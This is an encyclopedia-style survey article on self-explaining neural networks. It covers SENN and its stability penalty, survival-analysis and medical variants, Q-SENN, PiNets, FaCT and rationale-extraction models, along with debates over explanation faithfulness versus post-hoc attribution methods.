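# Self-explaining neural networks and built-in explanation modules

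## What it means for a network to explain its own predictions

A self-explaining neural network produces both a prediction and an explanation for it in its forward pass, the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The explanation is usually a set of weights, one for each part of the input or for each of a few recognisable properties, which the network combines to reach its output. Most other explanations of neural networks come from a separate procedure applied after training. Built-in explanations appeal to people because they show the user numbers that the network used, but people disagree about whether those numbers describe the network's behaviour well.

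### The linear model

Linear regression multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results: f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ. Suppose a lender scores the risk that an applicant will default, using the number of late payments in the past two years, debt as a share of yearly income (in units of ten percentage points) and years in the present job. Training has produced coefficients of +6, +5 and −2 and a constant of 10. An applicant with three late payments, debts of 40% of income and five years in the job then scores

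10 + (6 × 3) + (5 × 4) + (−2 × 5) = 10 + 18 + 20 − 10 = 38.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons for calling such a model interpretable. Its features have an anchor in observation: a late payment is an entry in a bank's records. Each coefficient carries a sign and a size, so late payments push the score up and years in the job pull it down. And the terms add, so the 18 points for late payments stay 18 points whatever the applicant's debts. It follows that one late payment fewer lowers the score by exactly 6, for this applicant and for every other. (All of this concerns how the model works. Whether late payments cause defaults is another question, and the coefficients do not settle it.)

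A deep network normally has none of the three properties. Its inputs may be pixels, which mean nothing individually. The network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so no input has a single coefficient, and the effect of each input depends on the values of the others. The network's slope with respect to each input can serve as that input's coefficient at one set of input values, but the slopes may be quite different at a slightly different set.

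### Explanations added after training

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network that is already trained. The simplest method computes the slope just mentioned, the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP divides the difference between the output and an average output among the features, using a rule from game theory. Such methods work on almost any network, including one that a company has downloaded and cannot redesign. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, name this as a main reason why industry prefers them.

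Cynthia Rudin, the best-known critic of post-hoc explanations, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such an explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even close agreement can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also shows heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph,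 and the two look essentially the same.

Rudin's first argument applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves small models. It applies less to a gradient, which is exact for very small changes and was never meant to replace the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a broader argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline inputs) and linear (where features do not interact, each gets the score it would get on its own). SHAP has both properties. They prove that for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such scores cannot reliably beat random guessing on questions like whether raising a feature raises the output. Linear models are an exception. The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP fails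 on any particular network, though the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets.

Critics also complain that post-hoc explanations are unstable. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) calls this a structural consequence of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, which no better method could correct. The experiment doesn't establish this, because even an exact gradient, which involves no approximation, changes quickly if the network's slope does. Post-hoc methods also contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

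One further difficulty, usually raised against post-hoc methods, also applies to built-in explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features correlate strongly, no ranking of them by importance can at once reflect the individual model, stay stable under retraining and put every feature in order. In their survey of 77 public datasets, SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining in 68%. The core proof does not depend on how the ranking was obtained, so it also covers rankings taken from a network's built-in explanation.

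### The parts of a built-in explanation, and what can be right or wrong about it

The designs closest to linear regression keep its weighted sum but use a network to compute the weights for each input. The weight given to an input feature or concept is called its relevance score, written θᵢ(x). Late payments might get a weight of 6 for one loan applicant and 2 for another who has held the same job for twenty years. A concept, written hᵢ(x), is a quantity computed from the input and meant to represent something a person would recognise, such as a number between 0 and 1 for "irregular income" computed from a year of bank statements. The product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is the concept's contribution, the amount it adds to the output. If irregular income has the value 0.8 and a relevance score of 10, it contributes 8 points.

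The contributions add up to the output by construction, but a sufficiently flexible θ(x) can make almost any function look like a weighted sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. A good explanation must therefore meet other requirements, for which the literature uses several terms.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network used to reach its output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who reads an explanation to find out whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation would lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, whether or not it is faithful.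 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use an invented example to show that a plausible explanation can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all.

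Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, so two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars should not get opposite reasons for the same score. (Caraker and colleagues use the word for a separate property, that rankings survive retraining.) Local correctness means that the relevance scores predict how the output changes when the input or the concepts change slightly. It can fail even when the contributions sum exactly to the output. For example, a network can compute x² as θ(x) times x, with θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the relevance score is 3 and the contribution is 9, which matches the output. But raising x to 3.1 increases the output by 0.61, about twice the 0.3 that a coefficient of 3 would predict.

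The last pair of terms, sufficiency and necessity, suits explanations that pick out a piece of the input. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else in the input is changed. It is necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself is removed or changed. If a network rates a film review as positive whenever it contains "superb" or "wonderful", then in a review with both words, "superb" is sufficient but not necessary. If a lender's network approves only applicants who have a steady income and no bankruptcy, a steady income is necessary for approval but not sufficient.

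Researchers turn these ideas into measurements in several ways. Write s(x) for the network's score for the class it predicted. Three common measures, as Shanklin and colleagues set them out, are:

- infidelity, which tests local correctness: the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the list of relevance scores and I is a change subtracted from the input. Lower is better.
- sufficiency: s(x) − s(x with only the selected words kept). Lower is better.
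- comprehensiveness, which tests necessity: s(x) − s(x with the selected words deleted). Higher is better.

They prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The word "faithful" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the test.

### Where these designs sit among self-explaining networks

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort the field into five families by the form of the explanation. In terms of the lender's network they look roughly like this:

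| Family | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| Attribution | A weight or a number of points for each feature |
| Function | An explicit curve or equation linking the variables |
| Concept | The degree to which "irregular income" and other named properties are present, and their effect on the score |
| Prototype | The stored past cases that this applicant most resembles |
| Rule | "If late payments exceed two and debt exceeds 40% of income, refuse" |

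Many networks combine families. Relevance scoring belongs to attribution, where the survey gives the general form as a sum of αᵢ(x)xᵢ plus a constant, α being its symbol for the relevance scores. Designs then differ in the constraint they put on the weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola push them towards the network's gradient. Attention mechanisms make them non-negative and have them sum to one. Subset selection allows only 0 or 1, so that an extractor selects a piece of the input as the explanation and a classifier predicts from that piece. (Here the choice of piece may itself signal the answer to the classifier without showing the evidence behind it, which is known as label encoding.)

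Concept-weighting designs fall into more than one of the survey's families. The concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from them, is in the concept family. The network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola can also learn concepts, but the survey classifies it under attribution. All concept designs risk concept leakage, where a concept variable carries information beyond what its label describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

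Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for computing contributions does not guarantee that those contributions are meaningful. Attention weights, for example, take part in the calculation but may not measure each word's importance, although researchers long read them that way. In older text models, the weights multiply internal representations that a recurrent network has already computed, and that network can mix information between words or move it between positions. A large weight at the position of "excellent" therefore need not mean that the word mattered.

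A chatbot's written account of its reasoning differs from a self-explaining network's explanation because the chatbot need not compute its output from that account. Still, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such accounts help an observer predict how 18 language models will answer related questions.

### Three views

On one view, an explanation is trustworthy because it is part of the calculation that produces the prediction. Rudin writes that inherently interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola extend the idea to deep networks, adding a training penalty to keep the weights stable.

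A more sceptical view holds that the part of the network that produces the explanation is another learned function, and that its output needs to be verified. Jacovi and Goldberg write that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

The third view is that one should first state a checkable condition that an explanation must meet, then train the network to meet it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require relevance scores to predict the effect of a change, for the kinds of change covered in training. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a small set of inputs that suffices for its prediction.

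The main disagreement is over whether a number describes a calculation just because the calculation uses it. Rudin's main example is a list of three rules about age and past crimes, which a reader can follow from beginning to end. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. In a self-explaining network, the final sum is just as easy to follow, but its weights come from a deep network that nobody can read. If we therefore need evidence that the weights describe the calculation, it is unclear which test should provide it, because the tests can contradict one another. When training enforces a condition, that condition may not hold on inputs unlike the training data, and it may not be the one the user cared about.

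## Networks that predict by a weighted sum of concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make the strongest case for the first view, that an explanation is trustworthy because it is part of the calculation. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes its output from concepts and relevance scores. Their argument also relies on the relevance scores behaving like the coefficients of a linear model, at least near the given input, so they add a term to the training loss that grows when the scores deviate from this behavior.

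### From fixed coefficients to concepts

They start from linear regression and loosen it in three steps. First, the coefficients may depend on the input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ,

where a deep network computes θ(x). To keep the weights readable as coefficients, the slope of f should stay close to θ(x₀) in a small region around any loan applicant x₀. The weights can then differ between applicants, but they change more slowly than the applications do.

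The next step replaces raw features with concepts, because a weight on a single pixel means little to anyone:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

The concepts can be totals over groups of inputs, distances to stored examples, or features that the network learns. They can also be measurements that experts designed, such as the raggedness and elongation of tissue that doctors look for in a suspected tumour. If h(x) = x, the concepts are the raw features.

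A more general function g can also replace the sum, giving f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)), though g is always a plain sum in the paper's experiments. With several classes, each concept gets one relevance score per class, and the user mainly needs the scores for the predicted class.

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), a framework for classifying such networks, lists SENN both among linear concept models and among mixtures of linear models. Both labels fit because SENN's output for any one input is a linear combination of concepts, and the weights can change from one input to the next.

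### The five conditions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model of this form self-explaining if it meets five conditions.

- **P1.** g is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each contribution. No contribution can then change the effect of another.
- **P2.** g never falls when a contribution rises. A positive contribution therefore cannot count against the output.
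- **P3.** θ is "locally difference bounded" by h. For every x₀ there are numbers δ > 0 and L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ. The weights cannot jump while the concepts barely move.
- **P4.** Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
- **P5.** The number of concepts, k, is small, so that a person can take in the whole list.

The explanation of f(x) is then the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). Linear models meet the definition, and so do nearest-neighbour classifiers.

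A designer can satisfy P1 and P2 by choosing a suitable g, such as a sum or a weighted sum with positive weights. The definition leaves P4 and P5 to the application, so training only has to enforce P3. When the concepts are the raw features, P3 is a weak condition, because L can be any number and can differ from one x₀ to the next. Any network whose weights vary smoothly therefore satisfies it. The explanation's usefulness depends on the size of L.

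P3 is stricter when the concepts are learned. If two neighbouring applicants have exactly the same concept values, the right-hand side is zero and their weights must be identical. θ therefore cannot depend on a detail of the application that no concept records, at least within that neighbourhood.

### The stability penalty

To turn P3 into something trainable, suppose for a moment that the weights were constants. The output would then depend on x only through the concepts, and the chain rule would give

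∇ₓf(x) = (∇ₕf)ᵀ J_h(x).

Here ∇ₓf is the list of slopes with respect to the inputs, ∇ₕf is the list of slopes with respect to the concepts, and J_h(x) is the Jacobian of h, a table showing how fast each concept changes with each input. For θ(x) to act as a list of coefficients, it should be close to ∇ₕf. That is hard to enforce directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola put θ(x) in the place of ∇ₕf and penalise the difference between the two sides:

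L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖.

Standard software can compute every term, so the penalty can go straight into the training loss.

For example, the function f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ can be written with the raw features as concepts, h(x) = x, and weights θ(x) = (2, 3x₁). At the point (1, 1), the weights and the contributions are both (2, 3), and the contributions add up to the output, 5. The slopes of f at that point are 2 + 3x₂ = 5 and 3x₁ = 3. Since J_h is the identity matrix here, the penalty is the length of the difference between the slopes and the weights, (5, 3) − (2, 3) = (3, 0), which is 3.

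The contributions correctly account for the sum, but someone who reads 2 as the coefficient of x₁ will expect a rise from 1 to 1.1 to add 0.2 to the output, when it adds 0.5. The missing 0.3 comes from the other term, because the weight on x₂ also depends on x₁. By the product rule, when g is a plain sum, the penalty equals ‖h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)‖, where J_θ is the Jacobian of the weights. It measures the part of the slope that comes from changes in the weights, which a reader misses by treating them as fixed coefficients.

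No weights on x₁ and x₂ can both match the slopes and give the correct output at this point. Matching the slopes requires weights of 5 and 3, but the contributions then add up to 8 instead of 5. The closest pair that still adds up to 5 is 3.5 and 1.5, which leaves a penalty of about 2.1. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network to learn a different function with less interaction between the features. A network that learns its concepts can avoid this. If its two concepts are x₁ and the product x₁x₂, the weights are constants, 2 and 3, and the penalty is zero everywhere. However, the interaction is now inside a concept, and the user has to understand what x₁x₂ stands for.

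The penalty measures local correctness and affects stability only indirectly. At (1, 0) the weights in the example are 2 and 3, the slopes are also 2 and 3, and the penalty is zero. The weight on x₂ still changes with x₁ as fast as before, but this goes unpenalised because x₂ is zero there, so the change has no effect on the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability separately and found SENN's explanations more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and other post-hoc methods.

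### Learning the concepts

When no expert has supplied concepts, SENN learns them along with the rest of the model. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, learned concepts should keep the relevant information in the input (fidelity), a few non-overlapping concepts should describe each input (diversity), and a person should understand each concept immediately (grounding).

For fidelity they train h as an autoencoder: a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the concept values alone, and training penalises the difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂. A sparsity term, which pushes most concept values towards zero on any given input, serves diversity. The full loss is

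L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂),

where L_y is the ordinary classification loss, L_h is the penalty on the concepts, and λ and ξ set how much the additional terms count.

This loss does not make the concepts understandable. The researchers interpret each concept afterwards by showing the user the training examples on which it has its highest values. In their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the top examples for one concept were mostly 7s, and the researchers interpreted it as "diagonal strokes". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network mistook a deer for a ship, and the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". This helps a user understand the error, but "diagonal strokes" and "blue background" are a person's summaries of a few pictures, and the concepts may respond to something else that those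 pictures have in common.

In every experiment, the part of the network that computes the weights θ was more complex than the part that computes the concepts h. For CIFAR-10, the first had five convolutional layers and the second had two. Much of the network's capacity therefore went into computing the weights, but the user sees only the resulting weights.

### Accuracy in 2018

The paper's accuracy results belong to the standards of 2018. On MNIST the network reached 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting tried, λ = 1. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which the paper describes as on par for regularised models of that size. On the COMPAS data it scored 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. (The label there was the risk score that COMPAS had assigned, so the network was imitating another model. It was not predicting who would reoffend.)

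These figures show that a deep network in this form can be trained with little loss of accuracy on easy tasks, but they are weaker evidence about hard ones. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, the researchers found a trade-off between accuracy and stability as λ grew, although the penalty often also improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting.

### Survival analysis

Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024), in *CoxSE*, applied SENN to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. The standard tool, the Cox model, multiplies a baseline risk that depends only on time by e raised to the power f(x), where f is a linear function of the subject's features x. CoxSE replaces the linear f with a SENN that uses the raw features as concepts. Its loss includes the gradient penalty, weighted by α, and a term, weighted by β, that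 pushes the relevance scores of unimportant features towards zero.

They compared CoxSE with three neural alternatives. DeepSurv replaces f with an unconstrained network. CoxNAM gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so features cannot interact. CoxSENAM, their hybrid, uses relevance scores like CoxSE, but computes each score from its own feature alone. They measured performance with the concordance index, the percentage of pairs of subjects that a model puts in the right order. Random guessing scores 50.

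| Model | Synthetic: squares only | Synthetic: squares and an interaction | FLCHAIN (7,874 people) | SEER (458,117 cancer patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Cox | 50.07 | 50.01 | 78.33 | 80.05 |
| DeepSurv | 75.30 | 77.92 | 78.45 | 84.35 |
| CoxNAM | 75.30 | 70.84 | 78.59 | 83.86 |
| CoxSENAM | 75.31 | 70.93 | 78.51 | 83.85 |
| CoxSE | 75.29 | 77.93 | 78.57 | 84.37 |

CoxSE matches the unconstrained network on every dataset, including the data with an interaction, where the additive models score seven points lower. This is good evidence that writing the output as a weighted sum with input-dependent weights does not reduce accuracy.

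It is less certain that the weights measure the sensitivity of the outcome to each feature, as Alabdallah and colleagues describe them. They cannot do so exactly for a risk function made of squares because, as with x² earlier, the weight that gives the correct contribution is only half the slope. A strong penalty would therefore worsen the fit, and the settings selected by cross-validation are consistent with this. On synthetic data with a linear risk, cross-validation selected α = 0.5 for CoxSE. On the other four datasets, α was between 0.000003 and 0.00004, so the penalty had very little influence on what the network learned.

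They also report that explanations from CoxSE and CoxSENAM were more stable than those from CoxNAM or from SHAP applied to DeepSurv. The comparison somewhat favours the new models, because their explanations are weights and the others are contributions. Even in a linear model, where each feature's weight is constant, its contribution changes with the feature's value.

Two of their findings suggest that an explanation shouldn't be trusted for its form alone. On the linear synthetic data, CoxNAM was as accurate as every other model but ranked the three features in the wrong order of importance, even though its output is an exact sum of their contributions. When eight of ten features were pure noise, CoxSENAM was best at ignoring the noise, while CoxSE attributed more importance to it than CoxNAM did on medium-sized datasets. Every weight in CoxSE depends on every feature, which makes noise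 hard to isolate, and raising β did not help.

The true importances are unknown for the real datasets, so the researchers compared each model's explanation with SHAP values computed for the same model. CoxSE and CoxSENAM agreed with SHAP much better than CoxNAM did. This agreement is mild support at most, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP can do no better than guessing on some questions about flexible models.

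### A medical version with a different penalty

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses SENN's three parts and three-part loss unchanged. Other recent work keeps the name but changes the conditions. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) describes a network that detects Parkinson's disease from pressure sensors in people's shoes. It computes 16 concepts and 16 relevance scores from each 1.28 seconds of walking, multiplies each concept by its score, and adds up the results.

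Its accuracy was about the same as that of four ordinary networks. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the network ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. It scored 0.916, and the five models together ranged from 0.909 to 0.926. The dataset is small, with 306 people, 92 of them healthy, and the confidence interval for the share of healthy people that the network correctly cleared runs from 49% to 86%. (The paper describes a 15% test set, which would be 46 people, but reports results on 92. It is therefore unclear whether the test group included the people used to tune the decision threshold.)

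Farfoura and colleagues make two changes that weaken the link to the original definition. First, they replace the gradient penalty with a penalty on the variance of each relevance score across a training batch. This pulls the scores of all inputs together, whether or not the inputs are similar, and does not compare the scores with the network's slopes. Second, they pass the sum through another small nonlinear network before the output. That network is not constrained to be monotone, so P2 may fail, and a contribution that raises the sum could in principle lower the predicted probability of disease.

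The concept names are the weakest part. To interpret the concepts, the researchers correlated each one with the sensors under eight regions of the feet. Every correlation was below 0.16 in absolute value, but they still gave the concepts clinical names such as "push-off power reduction" and "step length variability". The paper's abstract lists the three most discriminative concepts as disrupted midfoot loading, step-length variability and cadence asymmetry, while its results section lists push-off power, lateral stability and step-length variability. The names don't affect the network's calculations, but a doctor would read them, and P4 requires them to be right.

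### Making the weights constant

In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) argue that the original SENN lacked accuracy and did not extend to datasets more complex than MNIST. They replace its input-dependent weights with weights that are the same for every image. The weight between each class and each learned feature is +1, 0 or −1, times a common scale factor. P3 then holds automatically, and the computationally demanding gradient penalty is unnecessary.

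The method starts with an ordinary trained image classifier and selects 50 of its features. It fits a final layer with few nonzero weights, keeps only the largest weights, an average of five per class, and rounds each to plus or minus the same number. It then freezes this layer, trains the rest of the network further so that the features adapt to the classes they help predict, and repeats the cycle several times. With 200 bird species and five features per species, each of the 50 features is used for about 20 species, so it is more likely to respond to something general, like a belly or a wing, than to one particular species.

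| Accuracy with a ResNet-50 network (%) | CUB-2011 (200 bird species) | TravelingBirds | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 39.4 | 76.1 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 82.2 | 36.9 | not applicable |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

TravelingBirds is a version of the bird dataset in which the background indicates the species during training but not in the test. Q-SENN's large advantage on this dataset suggests that restricting a network to a few shared features can stop it from relying on the background. The size of the effect depends on the underlying network, and with an Inception network the improvement was only from 47.9% to 50.5%.

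Rounding had mixed results in the ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time. On the bird data, it reduced the single most important feature's share of an average prediction from 47% to 30%, so it does discourage features that detect a whole class. But the unrounded version was more accurate on TravelingBirds (70.0%), and its features more closely matched the dataset's labelled attributes, such as wing colour.

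Norrenbrock and colleagues named the features using CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For each feature, they ranked all the attributes in the bird dataset by their measured association with it. The attribute CLIP chose ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. CLIP did better at choosing within one type of attribute, such as wing colour, but the names are only rough guesses. The researchers have not tested the explanations on people, and they say such tests are necessary.

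Q-SENN's weights θ are constant, so they are exactly the slopes of the class score with respect to the features h, and anyone can check the final step by hand. The features come from a full-sized deep network that is as hard to read as any other, so the remaining difficulty in interpreting the model lies entirely in h.

The same group followed with *QPM* (2025), which chooses the features and assigns them to classes by solving a single optimisation problem. Every class gets the same number of features, and similar classes end up with similar sets. *CHiQPM* (2025) reports accuracy of 85.3%, 91.9% and 75.3% on three image datasets, compared with 84.6%, 91.8% and 74.3% for Q-SENN. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the approach to a large pretrained vision model.

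### Making the concepts fixed

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) think, in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, that SENN put its flexibility in the wrong place. An ordinary network already ends with a linear combination of learned features, so it has one black box, the part that computes the features. SENN with learned concepts has two, one that computes the concepts and one that computes their weights, and it multiplies their outputs. Lobet and Chiaromonte propose keeping the learned weights but applying them to features that the user chooses and already understands. The output of their PiNets is a + b Σ πᵢ(x)zᵢ, where the zᵢ are the chosen features (pixels in these experiments), the πᵢ(x) are the learned weights, or relevance scores, and a and b are a learned offset and scale.

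Lobet and Chiaromonte's most informative experiment is one in which the explanations failed. They generated simple images of squares, circles and triangles and trained PiNets to detect whether a triangle was present. The ideal explanation puts its weight on the triangle's pixels. In a PiNet, the decoder turns internal features into a weight for each pixel. A version with a very simple decoder classified the images accurately, but its weights located the triangles hardly better than chance. They conclude that the earlier layers had already computed the answer and that the decoder spread it over the pixels as weights that add up to the right total.

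The odd-looking weights are serious evidence against relying on the sum alone, even though they did take part in it and looking for triangles tests only plausibility. A network can compute its answer first and then produce contributions that always add up to it.

A decoder that built the weight map up gradually and preserved the layout of the image fixed most of the problem, and the weights fell on the triangles. Training with correct maps for 25 images, 3% of the training set, improved the weights further. Another version multiplies the image by its weights, feeds the result back into the network and penalises any change in the explanation. This made predictions more consistent between the original and the filtered image.

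A PiNet was trained on satellite photographs labelled only with the total flooded area, yet its weights formed a usable map of the water. This map overlapped less with hand-drawn maps than did the map from a network trained on such maps (0.256 against 0.332 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the PiNet's error in total area was less than half as large. Predicting an exact quantity evidently constrains where the weights go more than answering a yes-or-no question does.

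### Removing the separate weight network

The simple decoder could fail in this way because a separate part of the network was free to choose the weights. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use a design without such a part. They build on B-cos networks, in which each unit computes

(ŵᵀx) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is a fixed list of weights scaled to length one and cos(x, ŵ) measures how well the input lines up with it. There are no added constants. A whole layer therefore equals a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, and a stack of layers equals the product of those matrices. The relevance scores come directly out of the ordinary calculation.

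FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder partway through the network. The autoencoder rewrites the network's activity at each position in the image as a combination of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. The later layers receive only this version, so each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. Each concept's value is in turn an exact sum of contributions from pixels. For a basketball photograph that the network had labelled volleyball, this breakdown showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had contributed to both classes. On ImageNet, FaCT lowered accuracy by less than 3%.

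FaCT's design makes it much harder for the network to work out an answer first and then spread it over arbitrary weights. However, the weights need not equal the slopes, because the cosines also change with the input and FaCT has no penalty to keep weights and slopes close. The contributions therefore account for the current score but don't show how it would change if a concept became slightly stronger. FaCT also satisfies P5 only loosely, since thousands of concepts are available and many can be active in one image.

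Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's concept contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance and measuring the drop in the class score. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's own contributions than when they used post-hoc measures of importance, which is direct evidence that the contributions track what the network depends on. In a separate study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as easier to interpret than the channels of an ordinary B-cos network. At one intermediate layer, however, deleting just a few concepts destroyed most of the accuracy, because those concepts contribute to every decision, whatever the image shows. Their large contributions are accurate but explain almost nothing about why a particular image got its label.

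## Networks that choose part of the input and predict from it alone

SENN and its relatives compute their weights from the whole input, so any part of it may have influenced the output. Another design restricts what the predicting part of the network receives. An extractor e selects part of the input, and a classifier g predicts from that part alone:

f(x) = g(e(x)).

The selected part is the explanation. For one loan applicant, the extractor might pass on late payments and debt and hold back everything else.

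The argument for trusting such an explanation is that a classifier cannot have used what it never received. If the selected part leaves out the applicant's gender, we know without looking inside the classifier that it did not use it, though it may have used something that correlates with gender, such as occupation. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call these explanations faithful by construction, however complex the classifier is. SENN, by contrast, has to train its weights to behave like coefficients, which they do only approximately.

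The argument requires the selection to keep or remove each part of the input completely, and to apply to the raw input. A language model's internal representations mix information between words, as Jain and colleagues point out, so a classifier that receives the representations of only five words may still receive information from the whole text.

### Selecting words from beer reviews

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design for text. Its main task was to use the text of reviews on a beer website to predict the star ratings that reviewers gave for appearance, smell and palate. The training data contained only reviews and ratings, with no indication of which words to select.

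The extractor is a recurrent network that reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. In the simpler version it chooses each word independently, and in the other version each choice also depends on the earlier ones. The result is a list z with a 1 for every selected word and a 0 for every other word. The classifier reads only the selected words and predicts the rating y. Training minimises the expected value of

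cost(z, x, y) = ‖g(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words. In the paper's opening example, the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" explains a five-star rating for appearance. Its six words form one block with a switch at each end, so the total penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. For six isolated words, it would be 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews, which makes the penalty for the isolated words three times as large.

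Training is difficult because an all-or-nothing choice has no useful slope. A tiny change in the extractor's parameters usually leaves the selected words the same, so the ordinary gradient gives no hint about which words would have been better. Trying every selection is also impossible, since an average review has 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Lei and colleagues use sampling instead. The extractor assigns a probability p(z|x) to every selection, and the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the extractor's parameters equals

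E[cost(z, x, y) · ∇ log p(z|x)],

which they estimate from a few sampled selections. Each training step lowers the probability of the sampled selections in proportion to their cost, so cheap selections gain at the expense of costly ones. This method, known as REINFORCE, gives noisy estimates. The whole selection has a single cost, so a useful word that the extractor happens to pick along with ten useless ones becomes less likely too.

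Lei and colleagues tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence describes. They compared the extractor with a linear support vector machine and an attention network, and had each method select about the same share of the text, 13–14% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect (%) | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
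|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention network | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Extractor, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Extractor, dependent choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

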